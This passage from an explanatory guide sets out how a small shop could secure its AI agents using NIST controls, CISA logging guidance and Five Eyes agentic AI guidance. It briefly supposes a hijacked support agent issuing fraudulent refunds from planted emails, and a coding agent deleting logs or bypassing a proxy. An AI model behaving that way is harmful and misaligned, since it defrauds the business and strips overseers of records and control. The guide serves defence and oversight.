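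The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, is broader. A profile selects and prioritises outcomes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, for a particular purpose. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The first applies most directly to the shop's agents. But a profile mainly lists outcomes to achieve, so the shop would still have to choose the controls.

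SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and optional enhancements for many kinds of system. A control overlay adapts this catalogue to one kind of system by selecting, adding or removing controls, filling in values that the catalogue leaves open and explaining how to apply the controls. For example, AU-6 requires organisations to review their logs but lets them decide how often. An overlay for agents could recommend a frequency and specify that the review should include refused tool calls.

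NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. At the start of December, the project's page still had no draft of either agent overlay. The shop's support agent would fall under the single-agent overlay until the shop connected it to a finance agent, when the multi-agent overlay would become relevant.

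### Four controls to apply now

The catalogue is final, so a company can apply its controls to agents without waiting for an overlay. Four of these controls cover much of what the shop has already built.

| Control | What it requires, in brief | How the shop applies it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Users, and programs acting for them, have only the access their tasks require | The support agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote in | A request for another customer's record fails |
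| SC-7, boundary protection | The organisation monitors and controls traffic at the system's outer boundary and important internal ones | All agent traffic goes through the gateway | A connection to an unlisted address fails and appears in the log |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | The organisation protects logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Logs go to a system that the agents' accounts can't change | An attempt to edit an old entry fails |
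| SI-4, system monitoring | The organisation looks for attacks, signs of attacks and unauthorised connections | Refused calls, decoys and unusual refunds raise alerts | A test event reaches the person on duty |

The controls depend on one another. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-4* reproduces NIST's advice to place monitors at the boundaries that SC-7 covers and to watch for web traffic that bypasses the proxy. If the coding agent tries to connect directly to a website, the deployment should block the attempt under SC-7 and detect it under SI-4. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity*, which lists requirements for cloud services that US agencies use, includes two enhancements to SI-4. One connects separate detection tools into a single system, and the other adds automated analysis in near real time. Both suit agents because an agent can issue several refunds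 before anyone reads a log.

AU-9 protects logs only from *unauthorised* changes. If an administrator has given the coding agent's account permission to manage log files, the agent's deletions are authorised. The shop has to remove that permission under AC-6 before AU-9 offers much protection against the agent.

CISA's logging guidance also helps determine whether protected logs would be useful. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that a connected log can still be inadequate for an investigation if it arrives late, lacks details or has unreliable timestamps. The guidance includes checklists for finding these faults. Its baseline for federal agencies is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, which would have covered both the 72-day and 84-day delays described earlier.

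CISA also treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. If the shop uses a model to summarise an incident, it should keep the original entries and check the summary against them.

These controls were not written for hijacked agents, and a deployment can satisfy all four while an attacker steals small sums. A fraudulent $40 refund violates none of the first three, so only monitoring under SI-4 might catch it, and only if the logs link each payment to the email that led to it. An agent overlay could usefully require that link.

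### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is the government document that best fits the shop, because it advises organisations that use agents. Agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued it, and CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The US National Security Agency (NSA) encourages organisations that use agentic AI services, including those in the defence sector, to adopt the document's measures.

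CISA's summary lists privilege escalation, emergent behaviour and accountability gaps among the risks. Apostolu adds a larger attack surface and privilege creep, the gradual build-up of access that nobody removes, in *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*. Apostolu works for Okta, which sells identity software, but these risks are easy to find at the shop. The support agent's nine unused tools are excess access, and a refund that staff can't trace to an email is an accountability gap.

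The guidance recommends managing agents within existing security processes, denying them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and combining several layers of defence. It also recommends threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), continuous monitoring and regular security assessments. The shop can therefore add its agents to its existing risk register and incident plan, and doesn't need a separate security programme for AI.

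The agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks requires more judgement, because a task's name is a poor guide to its risk. The risk of answering customer email, for example, depends on whether the agent can also pay refunds or open other customers' records. The shop could start with the document summariser and add the support agent next, with employees issuing refunds as in its first month. It could allow automatic refunds once the planted-email tests, the per-ticket credentials and an after-hours shutdown drill have all succeeded.

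This approach delays some of the savings from automation, and a competitor might move faster. The delay does little harm with the support agent, since employees already know how to issue refunds. The coding agent is harder to introduce gradually, because even a small task may need a shell and downloaded packages. The shop can limit its early tasks to a copy of the website that holds no customer data and has no route to the live site.
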